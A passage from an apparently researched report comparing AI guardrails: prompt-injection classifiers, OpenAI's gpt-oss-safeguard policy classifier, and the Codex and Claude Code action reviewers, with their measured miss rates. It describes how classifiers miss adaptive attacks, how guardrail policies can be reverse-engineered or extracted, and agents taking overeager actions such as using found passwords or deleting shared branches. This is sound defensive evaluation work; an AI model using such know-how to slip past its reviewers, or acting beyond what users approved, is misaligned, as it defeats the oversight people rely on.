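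When Liu set PIGuard's threshold for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 95.1% of BIPIA's attacks but only 2.1% of AgentDojo's. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a confirmation that a password had been updated, and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None contained the attacks he used for testing, but they came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of document. He could run this check on only two of the 15 classifiers because the developers of the others, including Meta, had not published enough training data.

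PromptGuard 2 did better on agents' tool outputs. With the threshold again set for 1% false positives, the larger version caught 69.4% of the attacks on AgentDojo and 57.9% on τ-bench. At the default threshold, it flagged 0.6% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and none on τ-bench. But it caught only 10.4% of BIPIA's attacks. Horizon-Labs, a 2026 classifier trained on agent-style inputs, caught more attacks on all three benchmarks, with 82.2% on AgentDojo, 100% on τ-bench and 37.7% on BIPIA.

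Two other tests gave similar results. Mozilla.ai's documentation page for *Prompt Guard 2* lists a recall of 97.3% on one collection of attacks, almost exactly Meta's private figure. On another collection, it lists an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.235. If every flag was correct, that means a recall of about 13%. *WebAgentGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guardrail for web-browsing agents, reports a recall of about 2% for the larger PromptGuard on attacks against such agents.

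Outside results therefore support Meta's claims that PromptGuard raises few false alarms and catches most of AgentDojo's attacks. They don't support reading the 97.5% as a general detection rate. The classifier does well on explicit attempts to override instructions, which are the attacks Meta means it to catch, but it can miss nearly everything else. None of these tests covers AlignmentCheck, so the largest reduction in Meta's results still lacks an outside check.

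All of these tests also used fixed attacks. Meta warns on the model card that people may design attacks specifically to get past PromptGuard, and Liu treats his own detection rates as upper limits for the same reason. Vaughan cites research in which attackers who adapted to a guardrail succeeded more than half the time.

### Choosing a threshold

PromptGuard returns a score, so the operator has to choose a threshold. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 items a day and ten of them are malicious. These invented figures compare two thresholds:

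| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Attacks caught per day | 9 | 7 |
| Attacks missed per day | 1 | 3 |
| False alarms per day | about 1,000 | about 100 |

The lower threshold catches two more attacks and raises 900 more false alarms, or 450 for each extra attack. It is worth using if a missed attack costs more than 450 times as much as a false alarm. In general, the lower threshold is better when

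(malicious items) × (gain in recall) × (cost of a miss) > (harmless items) × (rise in false positive rate) × (cost of a false alarm)

If an employee needs two minutes to clear each false alarm, the lower threshold adds 30 hours of work a day. A firm might accept that to stop two fraudulent payments of £50,000, but probably not to stop two attempts to make its agent write a silly reply. The balance also depends on how many attacks arrive. With 100 malicious items a day instead of ten, there would be only 45 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

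An operator can measure the false positive rate fairly easily by running the filter on its own harmless traffic. Public benchmarks are often too small for this. The smaller PromptGuard flagged none of Liu's 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, but by a common statistical rule (three divided by the number of items) the true rate could still be as high as 0.9%, or nearly 900 false alarms a day at 100,000 items a day. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless items without a single flag, which the agent in this example reads in under an hour.

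Recall is harder to measure because real attacks are rare and the operator doesn't know about the ones it missed. The operator can plant public attacks in copies of its own emails, as Liu did with tool outputs, and treat the measured recall as a best case. It also has to estimate how many attacks to expect and how serious each kind of mistake would be. No vendor can supply those estimates, since they depend on what the agent is allowed to do.

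Access to the code and weights lets the operator do more than move the threshold. Meta recommends training the filter further on the operator's own data, which can improve accuracy and reduce false alarms. Further training also makes the operator's copy differ from the one attackers can practise on. Changing the filter's input can also help. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, leaving only the values, PIGuard's false positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it still caught about as many attacks.

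An operator could also use the lower threshold to flag items without blocking them, then run AlignmentCheck only on tasks that involve a flagged item. If AlignmentCheck performed as it did on Meta's private data, with 83% detection and 2.5% false positives, it would catch about 7.5 of the nine flagged attacks and leave about 25 of the 1,000 false alarms. Both results would be better than those from the higher threshold. However, the calculation assumes that the two components make independent mistakes, and Meta's AgentDojo results suggest that their mistakes are not fully independent.

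### Pattern lists and classifiers

Anyone can easily read LlamaFirewall's default pattern list. An operator can see that it blocks phone numbers, and an attacker can see that it blocks only one injection phrase, and which one. How much this helps the attacker depends on the pattern. Publishing a pattern for credit card numbers reveals almost nothing, because their format is common knowledge. A list of suspicious phrases reveals much more, because it shows an attacker which phrases to avoid.

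Nobody can read PromptGuard's 86 million parameters the way they can read a list of rules. Operators and attackers both have to run the classifier on examples and look at the scores. This takes more effort than reading a list, but a program can do most of it. Attacks found this way may also work on closed classifiers. Operators can run the same tests to learn how often the classifier fails on those examples, but no number of tests will produce a complete list of what it blocks.

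Patterns are also easier to replace than a classifier, which usually has to be retrained to change what it blocks. An operator can add a pattern in a minute and predict exactly what it will block, without affecting the others. It can also keep its own patterns private while running them with Meta's public code. The patterns then work a little like the key to a cipher, though an attacker can guess a banned phrase far more easily.

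Despite these advantages, patterns aren't a good substitute for a classifier on ordinary language. Cloudflare's engineers write in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that keyword lists can work for precise subjects but miss context. A broad enough list can also stop the agent from doing its work. In *CT0* (2026), a study of AI models for cybersecurity, a fixed regex guard stopped all 64 attacks in a test on AgentDojo, but the agent completed 18 of the 64 attacked tasks, compared with 42 without a guard.

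## OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard: an open classifier that applies a private policy

An operator can easily adjust PromptGuard's threshold, but changing what it classifies as malicious requires retraining. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI released two models that instead apply a policy the operator writes in ordinary language. The models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, have 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. OpenAI fine-tuned them from its general-purpose gpt-oss models for classification, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and share them.

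Each model takes a policy and a text, and returns a label with its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with a traditional classifier, which doesn't take the policy as input. People label thousands of examples according to the policy, and the classifier learns whatever separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones. If the policy changes, someone has to retrain the classifier, usually with new labels, whereas an operator using gpt-oss-safeguard edits the policy document.

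OpenAI first developed this approach for its own products, in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained the tool on labelling tasks, rewarding answers that matched the judgements of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new product with a strict policy, then adjusts the policy after seeing how people use the product. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

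ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that promotes open-source safety software, worked with OpenAI on testing and documentation. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* argues that closed systems concentrate risk, and describes the release as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. For the same reason, if someone finds a serious weakness, OpenAI can publish a better version but can't recall the old one. ROOST isn't a neutral judge of the release, since OpenAI helped found the $27 million organisation with Google, Discord and Roblox, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

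### One policy before and after an edit

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), written with ROOST, recommends that a policy include instructions, definitions, criteria for each label and a few borderline examples. Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens, a page or less, work best. The guide also advises writers to avoid vague words such as "usually" and to specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict.

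The firm in the invoice example could use a shorter policy for incoming emails:

> Instructions: Answer 1 if the email breaks this policy and 0 if it does not.
>
> Definition: "Bank details" means an account number, sort code or IBAN.
>
> Breaks the policy (1): The email asks the firm to pay a supplier using new bank details.
>
> Allowed (0): Any other email, including one that repeats a supplier's existing bank details.

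Suppliers do sometimes change banks, and the bookkeeper grows tired of releasing genuine emails. She adds a line: "Exception: answer 0 if the email refers to a phone call in which the bookkeeper confirmed the change." These are the labels that the two versions call for:

| Email | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| "We have changed banks. Please pay invoice 4471 to the account below." | 1 | 1 |
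| "As confirmed by phone with your bookkeeper, we have changed banks. Please pay invoice 4471 to the account below." | 1 | 0 |
| "Invoice 4471 is attached. Our bank details have not changed." | 0 | 0 |

The edit takes effect as soon as she saves it. A trained classifier would need many labelled emails that mention such calls to learn the same exception.

The edit is also a security mistake. The model receives only the policy and the email, so it can't verify that anyone made the call, and an attacker who knows about the exception only has to mention a call. It would be better for the bookkeeper to have these emails sent to her for review, as the guide recommends for ambiguous cases. The supplier check would still block a payment to an unknown account.

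The model's reasoning can help her find such problems by showing which rule it applied. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy. The reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model followed the policy.

### OpenAI's tests

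For its internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label was right under all of them. It also used two public datasets, a moderation set it released in 2022 and ToxicChat, which contains users' messages to an open-source chatbot. The comparison included gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general-purpose model.

| Model | Correct under every policy | 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
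|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The extra training clearly helped with several policies at once, adding 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, but it added only 2.5 to 4.2 points on the public sets. The smaller model's 0.4-point lead over gpt-5-thinking could easily be chance, and OpenAI gives no sample size. But even a tie would be useful to an operator, because the smaller model costs far less to run.

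OpenAI also doesn't say how many policies the internal test combined, which makes 46.3% hard to interpret. If there were five and the model's mistakes were independent, it would have been right about 86% of the time under each policy. With ten policies, the figure would be about 93%. Outsiders can't rerun the test, because they have the model but not the test items or the policies. The texts in the two public sets are available, but OpenAI labelled them using internal policies and a handwritten prompt that the report does not reproduce.

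Messages to a chatbot also reveal little about how the models would handle text that an attacker has planted for an agent. The closest figures come from a test of the models as chatbots, in which user messages were written to make them break an instruction in the system message. The 120b model followed the instruction 73% of the time and the 20b model 51%, both worse than the gpt-oss models they came from. OpenAI considers this less important because it does not recommend the models for chat. However, according to the user guide, operators should put the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message, and an attacker may have written that text. Operators should test how often the same failure happens during classification.

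OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more complex risks. It also says that the models take a lot of time and computing power, because they write out their reasoning before each label. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send to Safety Reasoner, so any attack they miss never reaches Safety Reasoner. OpenAI also sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait.

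### Outside tests in 2026

An exception like the bookkeeper's turns out to be hard for the models when it appears in a long policy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule that each conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 separate rules. A harder set added exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can turn acceptable behaviour into one. The hardest set expressed similar rules through invented concepts that the models could not have met in training. These are the shares of cases in which a model named exactly the right rules:

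| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The 120b model applies an exception fairly often when the exception is already matched with the right rule, but it almost never gets the full answer when it has to sort through the whole policy. An operator can do the matching in advance and check each rule separately, but the policies with exceptions averaged 29 rules, so each text would need about 29 calls to the model. The test is also stricter than many operators need. Conversations in these sets broke about six rules on average, and a firm that only wants to block bad emails needs to detect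 just one.

Related studies give operators another reason to test every edit. *LPG* (2026) describes an experiment that deleted only the rule an unsafe text had broken, which made "safe" the correct label. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its label in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained as a guardrail, did so in only 36%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that models responded strongly to stricter or looser policies but also changed some labels when a policy was reworded but kept its meaning. Neither result is for gpt-oss-safeguard, but the bookkeeper would be wise to keep a few hundred emails with known labels and run them again after each edit.

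Being able to apply a custom policy does help when ready-made categories fit the job badly. *SafePro* (2026) tests guardrails on unsafe instructions to agents that do professional work. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected only 50.5% of them, but that was far more than the 10.9% detected by Qwen3Guard, whose policy is built in.

For common kinds of harm, a trained classifier has since outperformed gpt-oss-safeguard on its developer's own benchmark, as OpenAI had warned could happen. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection released Iris Content Guard, an open-weight classifier that takes no policy as input and scores each text in 14 fixed categories. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on 60,361 labelled records and another 106,978 scored by a larger model. On Reflection's benchmark, Iris reached an F1 score of 88.8%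 for users' requests and 89.0% for assistants' responses. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 12 to 24 points lower and used about three times as much computing power.

Part of the gap for requests comes from where each model draws the line. By default, Iris flagged 11.6% of safe requests and the 20b model only 4.8%. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed each model to flag at most 5% of safe items, the gap remained:

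| Harmful items caught, with at most 5% of safe items flagged | Requests | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 78.6% | 93.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 66.1% | 35.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 62.3% | 31.0% |

The large difference for responses has to do with thresholds. Ovalle and colleagues derived a score from the probability that gpt-oss-safeguard assigned to each label, and most of those scores were close to 0 or 1. Raising the threshold enough to remove some false alarms therefore removed many correct detections too. Operators can trade missed attacks against false alarms with PromptGuard, but they will find that difficult with gpt-oss-safeguard.

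Reflection made both the benchmark and Iris, the winning classifier, and the benchmark follows the policy that Iris learned. Iris's lead is smaller on outside data. Across four public sets of requests with their original labels, it averaged an F1 of 81.6%, against 72.2% for the 20b model and 69.0% for the 120b model. Ovalle and colleagues did not test agents' tool calls. The invoice firm couldn't add a rule about bank details to Iris without retraining it.

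### How much a private policy hides

An operator that runs gpt-oss-safeguard on its own machines can keep its policy private, even though attackers can download the same model. This resembles Kerckhoffs's arrangement, in which the cipher is known and the key is secret, but a policy is a much weaker secret than a key.

An attacker can roughly guess most policies, unlike a good key, because they forbid roughly what people would expect. Without seeing the firm's policy, he can guess that it covers changes to bank details, write a similar policy, and test his emails against it on his own computer. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if a well-guessed policy raised each tested email's chance of passing from 50% to 80%, his chance of success before a ban would rise from 83% to 95%.

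Replacing a policy also gives less protection than replacing a key, which makes the old key useless for reading new messages. A reworded policy that forbids the same emails should produce the same labels as before, and any difference is a model error. The firm would have to forbid different things to make the old policy less useful to the attacker, and it has little reason to change what it considers fraud every month.

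Some attacks may not depend on the policy's wording. Nolan (2025), in the Fortune article *OpenAI's new safety tools*, explains that access to a classifier's weights makes it easier to write prompts that make the classifier ignore its policy. Such a prompt could work against many operators with different policies.

The policy can also leak through the model's output. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could extract the exact text of the system message, where operators put the policy. The 120b model withheld the text in 99% of these tests and the 20b model in 87%. An operator can avoid this leak by showing outsiders only the decision and keeping the model's reasoning for its own staff.

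However, a guardrail's decisions alone can reveal a lot about its policy. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) approximated the rules of closed commercial guardrails from outside, with a rule-matching rate above 0.92, for less than $85. Operators, including vendors who keep the whole guardrail closed, should therefore expect that anyone who can submit many texts and see the results will eventually learn most of what the policy forbids. The invoice firm is less exposed than a public chatbot because it can hold a suspicious email without telling the sender.

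A private policy still hides details that are hard to guess, such as the bookkeeper's exception for phone calls. It also lets a firm mention staff, customers or past frauds that it would not want to publish. But users can't read the rules that determine whether their messages get through. By contrast, OpenAI publishes the approval policy for its coding agent Codex.

### The dispute over releasing the weights

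A week after the release, Nolan asked several researchers whether it would help attackers. David Krueger, an AI safety professor at the research institute Mila, said it would make these classifiers "and other similar safeguards" easier to get around.

Some evidence supports the second half of that claim. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, found that access to an open detector modestly raised the success rate of attacks on a closed one in most of their tests. So a vendor that keeps its own guardrail secret can still lose some protection when another company publishes a similar one. The study predates gpt-oss-safeguard and doesn't show how much this release helped attackers, who already had other open detectors to practise on.

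OpenAI may have more to lose than other vendors, because gpt-oss-safeguard uses the same approach as Safety Reasoner, the model that protects OpenAI's own products. If the two models make similar mistakes, people can look for weaknesses in those products by running gpt-oss-safeguard on their own computers. Outsiders can't measure the similarity without access to Safety Reasoner. Vasilios Mavroudis, a research scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, told Nolan that OpenAI probably considers the risk low, since it has other safeguards and employs people to attack its models.

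Mavroudis expects publication to cause some short-term harm but produce stronger defences in the long run. This happened with ciphers, but only works if someone fixes the flaws researchers find, and Anderson's argument also depends on this. Fixing a flaw in gpt-oss-safeguard usually requires further training, and every operator then has to replace its copy. On the model's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI commits to using feedback from ROOST's community in future releases. More than a year after the launch, Ovalle and colleagues were still comparing Iris with the 2025 models.

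Openness has clearly helped researchers find weaknesses. It let Zhang and colleagues measure how exceptions confuse the 120b model, and it let Ovalle and colleagues show that the model's scores are hard to adjust. Rival developers can use both findings. But these studies measured accuracy on fixed collections of text, without attackers who adapted to the guardrail. They show that open guardrails are becoming more accurate, but they do not yet show the resistance to attack that Mavroudis predicted.

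Robert Trager, codirector of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that determined attackers will succeed whether or not the weights are public, so developers may as well have open tools that stop less determined ones. He said his group had recently come across a method that bypassed all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time.

His argument works well for an operator that would otherwise have no classifier, and Mavroudis made a similar point about small companies that could not train their own. Such a company gains protection against careless or casual attackers and loses nothing, since it had no secret guardrail to expose. An operator that would otherwise use a good closed classifier has a harder choice, because publication may make the open one easier to defeat.

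Trager's division between determined and casual attackers also stops holding once they communicate, as Swire's model allows, because casual attackers can copy a prompt that a skilled one has posted online. Determined attackers are the most likely to steal £50,000 from the invoice firm. If they will get past the classifier anyway, the firm has more reason to rely on the supplier check for payments and to use gpt-oss-safeguard mainly to reduce the number of bad emails.

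### Whose definition of safety

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a different concern in a VentureBeat interview that Nolan quotes. He thought that if the whole industry adopted OpenAI's standards, it would risk "institutionalizing one particular perspective on safety". ROOST responds that organisations can use their own policies instead of OpenAI's.

That answer is only partly convincing, because a written policy never covers everything. If a policy forbids "harassment" without defining it, the model has to rely on its training, which OpenAI chose. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that one team at a December 2025 event examined this by asking gpt-oss-safeguard to judge controversial statements without giving it a policy. An operator can reduce the influence of OpenAI's training by defining its terms and adding examples, though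 the results from *LPG* suggest that some guardrail models keep making the same judgments even after the policy has changed.

Ready-made policies could spread OpenAI's views more directly. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) introduced policies for six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods. OpenAI wrote them with advice from outside groups such as Common Sense Media, and formatted them as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. It calls them a starting point, encourages developers to adapt them, and notes that they do not reflect all of its internal policies. A small company with no safety staff may well use them unchanged. An operator that does so also gives up the secrecy of its policy, because attackers can read the published text.

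The industry shows little sign so far of settling on gpt-oss-safeguard. Chang and colleagues put its downloads at more than 40,000 a month by December 2025, while one open image filter had 90.5 million. Mozilla.ai has added the model to its any-guardrail library, and the library's documentation page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*, tells operators to supply their own policy. Competing models have also appeared. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes an open model from Mistral AI that answers a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether it promotes violence, and gives a score that operators can compare with a threshold.

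The better accuracy of trained classifiers may be a bigger obstacle to the variety Thickstun wants. Iris is cheaper and more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard on Reflection's tests, but its weights encode Reflection's policy. An operator who chooses Iris also accepts Reflection's definition of harm, and changing that definition takes far more work than editing a written policy.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its next safety classifier, which looks for images of child sexual abuse. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations can use it for free if OpenAI approves them and they have a way to review and report what it finds. Restricting access probably makes it harder for offenders to practise evading the classifier. It also prevents most outsiders from measuring the classifier's errors, but they could hardly do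 so even with the weights, since possessing the test images is a crime in most countries.

OpenAI published error rates instead, in a model card dated 16 November 2026. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that includes some people from ROOST, uses the card to compare results across racial groups. The classifier's main signal caught about 61% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those tagged as showing children from the other groups. Other developers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so outsiders can't tell whether their products have the same gap.

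## Codex and Claude Code: two ways of publishing the rules for approving an agent's actions

Operators can also use written policies to control what an agent does. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents, which edit files and run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). A wrong command can delete a team's work or send its passwords to a stranger, so both products can stop and ask the user before doing anything risky. In spring 2026, both companies released a mode in which a second model answers these requests instead of the user. OpenAI put this second model's exact policy and the code that runs the review in a public repository. Anthropic keeps Claude Code's source closed, but anyone who installs the product can print the default approval rules and change them.

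### Why the companies replaced human approval

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests at 93%. By August it was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more carefully than commands.

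Many users avoid approval requests. By June, 49.5% of people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a general programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

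OpenAI had the same problem with its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a "sizable minority" of internal users let Codex run any command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off. A model that reviews commands therefore often replaces an inattentive person or no reviewer at all, so it can be an improvement even if it makes many mistakes.

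### Codex: a public policy behind a sandbox

In Codex, most actions stay inside a sandbox and need no review. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands, but it can't use the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything else. With Auto-review on, the request goes to a separate agent. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

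The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, its tool calls and their results, and the proposed action. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation page, Codex stops the current task after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer also reviews the retry and may refuse it again.

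The policy consists of two text files in Codex's public repository, a template and a default policy. It tells the reviewer to block actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings and destroying data irreversibly. A company can replace the section about its own circumstances. Individual users can also write a policy in their settings, but the company's version takes precedence. OpenAI advises them to copy the whole default and then edit it.

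OpenAI's staff have used their own version of the reviewer prompt. *Use workspace requirements for guardian prompt override*, a change to the public code, tells OpenAI's administrators to keep that version in line with the public default except for "intentional OpenAI-only additions". Any other company could do the same, but OpenAI's additions mean that outsiders can't assume the public policy is the one OpenAI tested on its own staff's work. Trębacz and colleagues don't say which version they used.

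OpenAI (2026) has also published extracts from its internal Codex settings. These settings require staff to keep Codex in its sandbox, block a public text-sharing site, and allow a few read-only commands without review. Vendors seldom publish any of the configuration they use themselves, and other operators can copy these settings.

Trębacz and colleagues briefly explain the openness by saying they expect useful oversight of agents to require real deployments, adversarial testing and "community scrutiny". Anderson similarly argues that outside testers eventually find more than a company's own staff, but here the reviewer model, which is part of what outsiders need to test, is closed.

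### Claude Code: rules that users can print

Claude Code's auto mode doesn't require a sandbox, although one is available. Tools that only read files run without review. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can check and undo them with version control. Most shell commands, web requests and other actions go to a classifier, unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule.

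The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before deciding again. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action. Anthropic also removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions. A separate filter scans those results and warns the agent if it detects such instructions.

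Codex's reviewer reads both the agent's updates and the tool results, so it has more information than Claude Code's classifier but is also more exposed to hostile text. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent looks up a job number, Claude Code's classifier can't tell from the number whose job it is.

In an example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete all that matched a pattern. Auto mode is meant to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

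Typing `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the default rules. In March, operators could edit three parts of the policy: what counts as trusted in their environment, what to block, and what to exempt. Anthropic has since split the blocking rules in two, so Anthropic's current documentation describes four lists:

- The environment list names trusted code repositories, storage and internet domains. By default it contains only the current project and its linked repositories.
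- Soft blocks cover destructive actions that a user can still authorise by asking for exactly that action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise overwriting the shared history of the code, but "force-push this branch" does.
- Hard blocks apply whatever the user says. The built-in one forbids sending private data outside the trusted environment.
- Exceptions override soft blocks.

Users write all of these in ordinary sentences. They can't edit the template around the lists. This template tells the classifier how to work out a command's real effect and whether the user agreed to it. Anthropic describes the template in its March post, but the command that prints the lists doesn't print the template. The product's source is closed, apart from the accidental release that month.

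A small editing mistake can remove many of the rules. If a firm adds one soft block of its own and leaves out the word `$defaults`, its list replaces the built-in one, including the soft blocks on force-pushing and on releasing software to customers. A second command prints the rules in force, so the firm can check the result of an edit without seeing the source code.

Companies also need to know which rules their staff can override. A developer's personal exception can cancel the company's soft block, and Anthropic says the combination is not a "hard policy boundary". A company that wants an absolute ban has to use a separate fixed rule, which Claude Code checks before it calls the classifier. Claude Code ignores classifier rules stored in a project's folder, so a downloaded project can't add exceptions.

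### What the companies measured

Both companies published error rates when they introduced these modes, but from different kinds of data.

| Published figure | Data | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Codex approves 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox | Real requests from OpenAI's internal use | Not stated |
| Codex has 90.3% recall on overeager actions | Synthetic | Not stated |
| Codex has 99.3% recall on prompt injection | Synthetic | Not stated |
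| Claude Code has a 0.4% false positive rate | Real tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 |
| Claude Code misses 17% of overeager actions | Real | 52 |
| Claude Code misses 5.7% of attempts to send data out | Synthetic | 1,000 |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a password it happened to find.

The 99.1% measures convenience. It is the share of user-approved requests that the reviewer also approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100%. Trębacz and colleagues based their safety figures on invented cases because OpenAI's real traffic contains too few dangerous ones. The 99.3% recall covers only three kinds of injected attack: running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When they included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although they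 considered most of the extra misses not serious enough to block.

The miss rates for overeager actions, 9.7% for Codex and 17% for Claude Code, don't establish that Codex is safer. OpenAI wrote its test cases, whereas Anthropic collected real ones, which may be harder to judge. The companies may also differ on which actions count as helpful and which as overeager.

Anthropic's 17% is very uncertain as well. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. With p = 9/52, n = 52 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula for a 95% confidence interval is

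(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives a range of 9.4% to 29.7%. The true miss rate could be about one in eleven or nearly one in three. The other two figures are much firmer, with ranges of about 4.4% to 7.3% for the synthetic cases and 0.3% to 0.5% for false positives. To know the 17% to within three percentage points, Anthropic would need about 600 real cases. These take time to collect, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous and somebody has to notice.

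The interval also doesn't account for any bias in how Anthropic chose the 52 cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may handle better or worse.

Anthropic published the results of each stage. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Adding the second stage cut wrongly blocked calls to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic advises users not to substitute auto mode for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

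### Making auto mode the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In Codex, a person still reviews requests by default, and OpenAI's documentation tells users to enable Auto-review in the settings.

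Anthropic justified the change mainly with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through each session one permission request was replaced with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

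Human review added almost nothing to the classifier. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Neither blocked another 110. Using both together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. Testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

These testers had little to lose because the code wasn't theirs. A developer with access to a real customer database might read more carefully, though the 97% approval rate among actual users suggests many don't. The commands were also obviously dangerous, so the 89% probably overstates how well auto mode handles subtler ones.

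Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

Before the change, Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, as an outside tester. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier against them. The miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret for a second test, in which auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed.

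Another company, Trajectory Labs, compared Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models with auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models without it | 0.09% on average |
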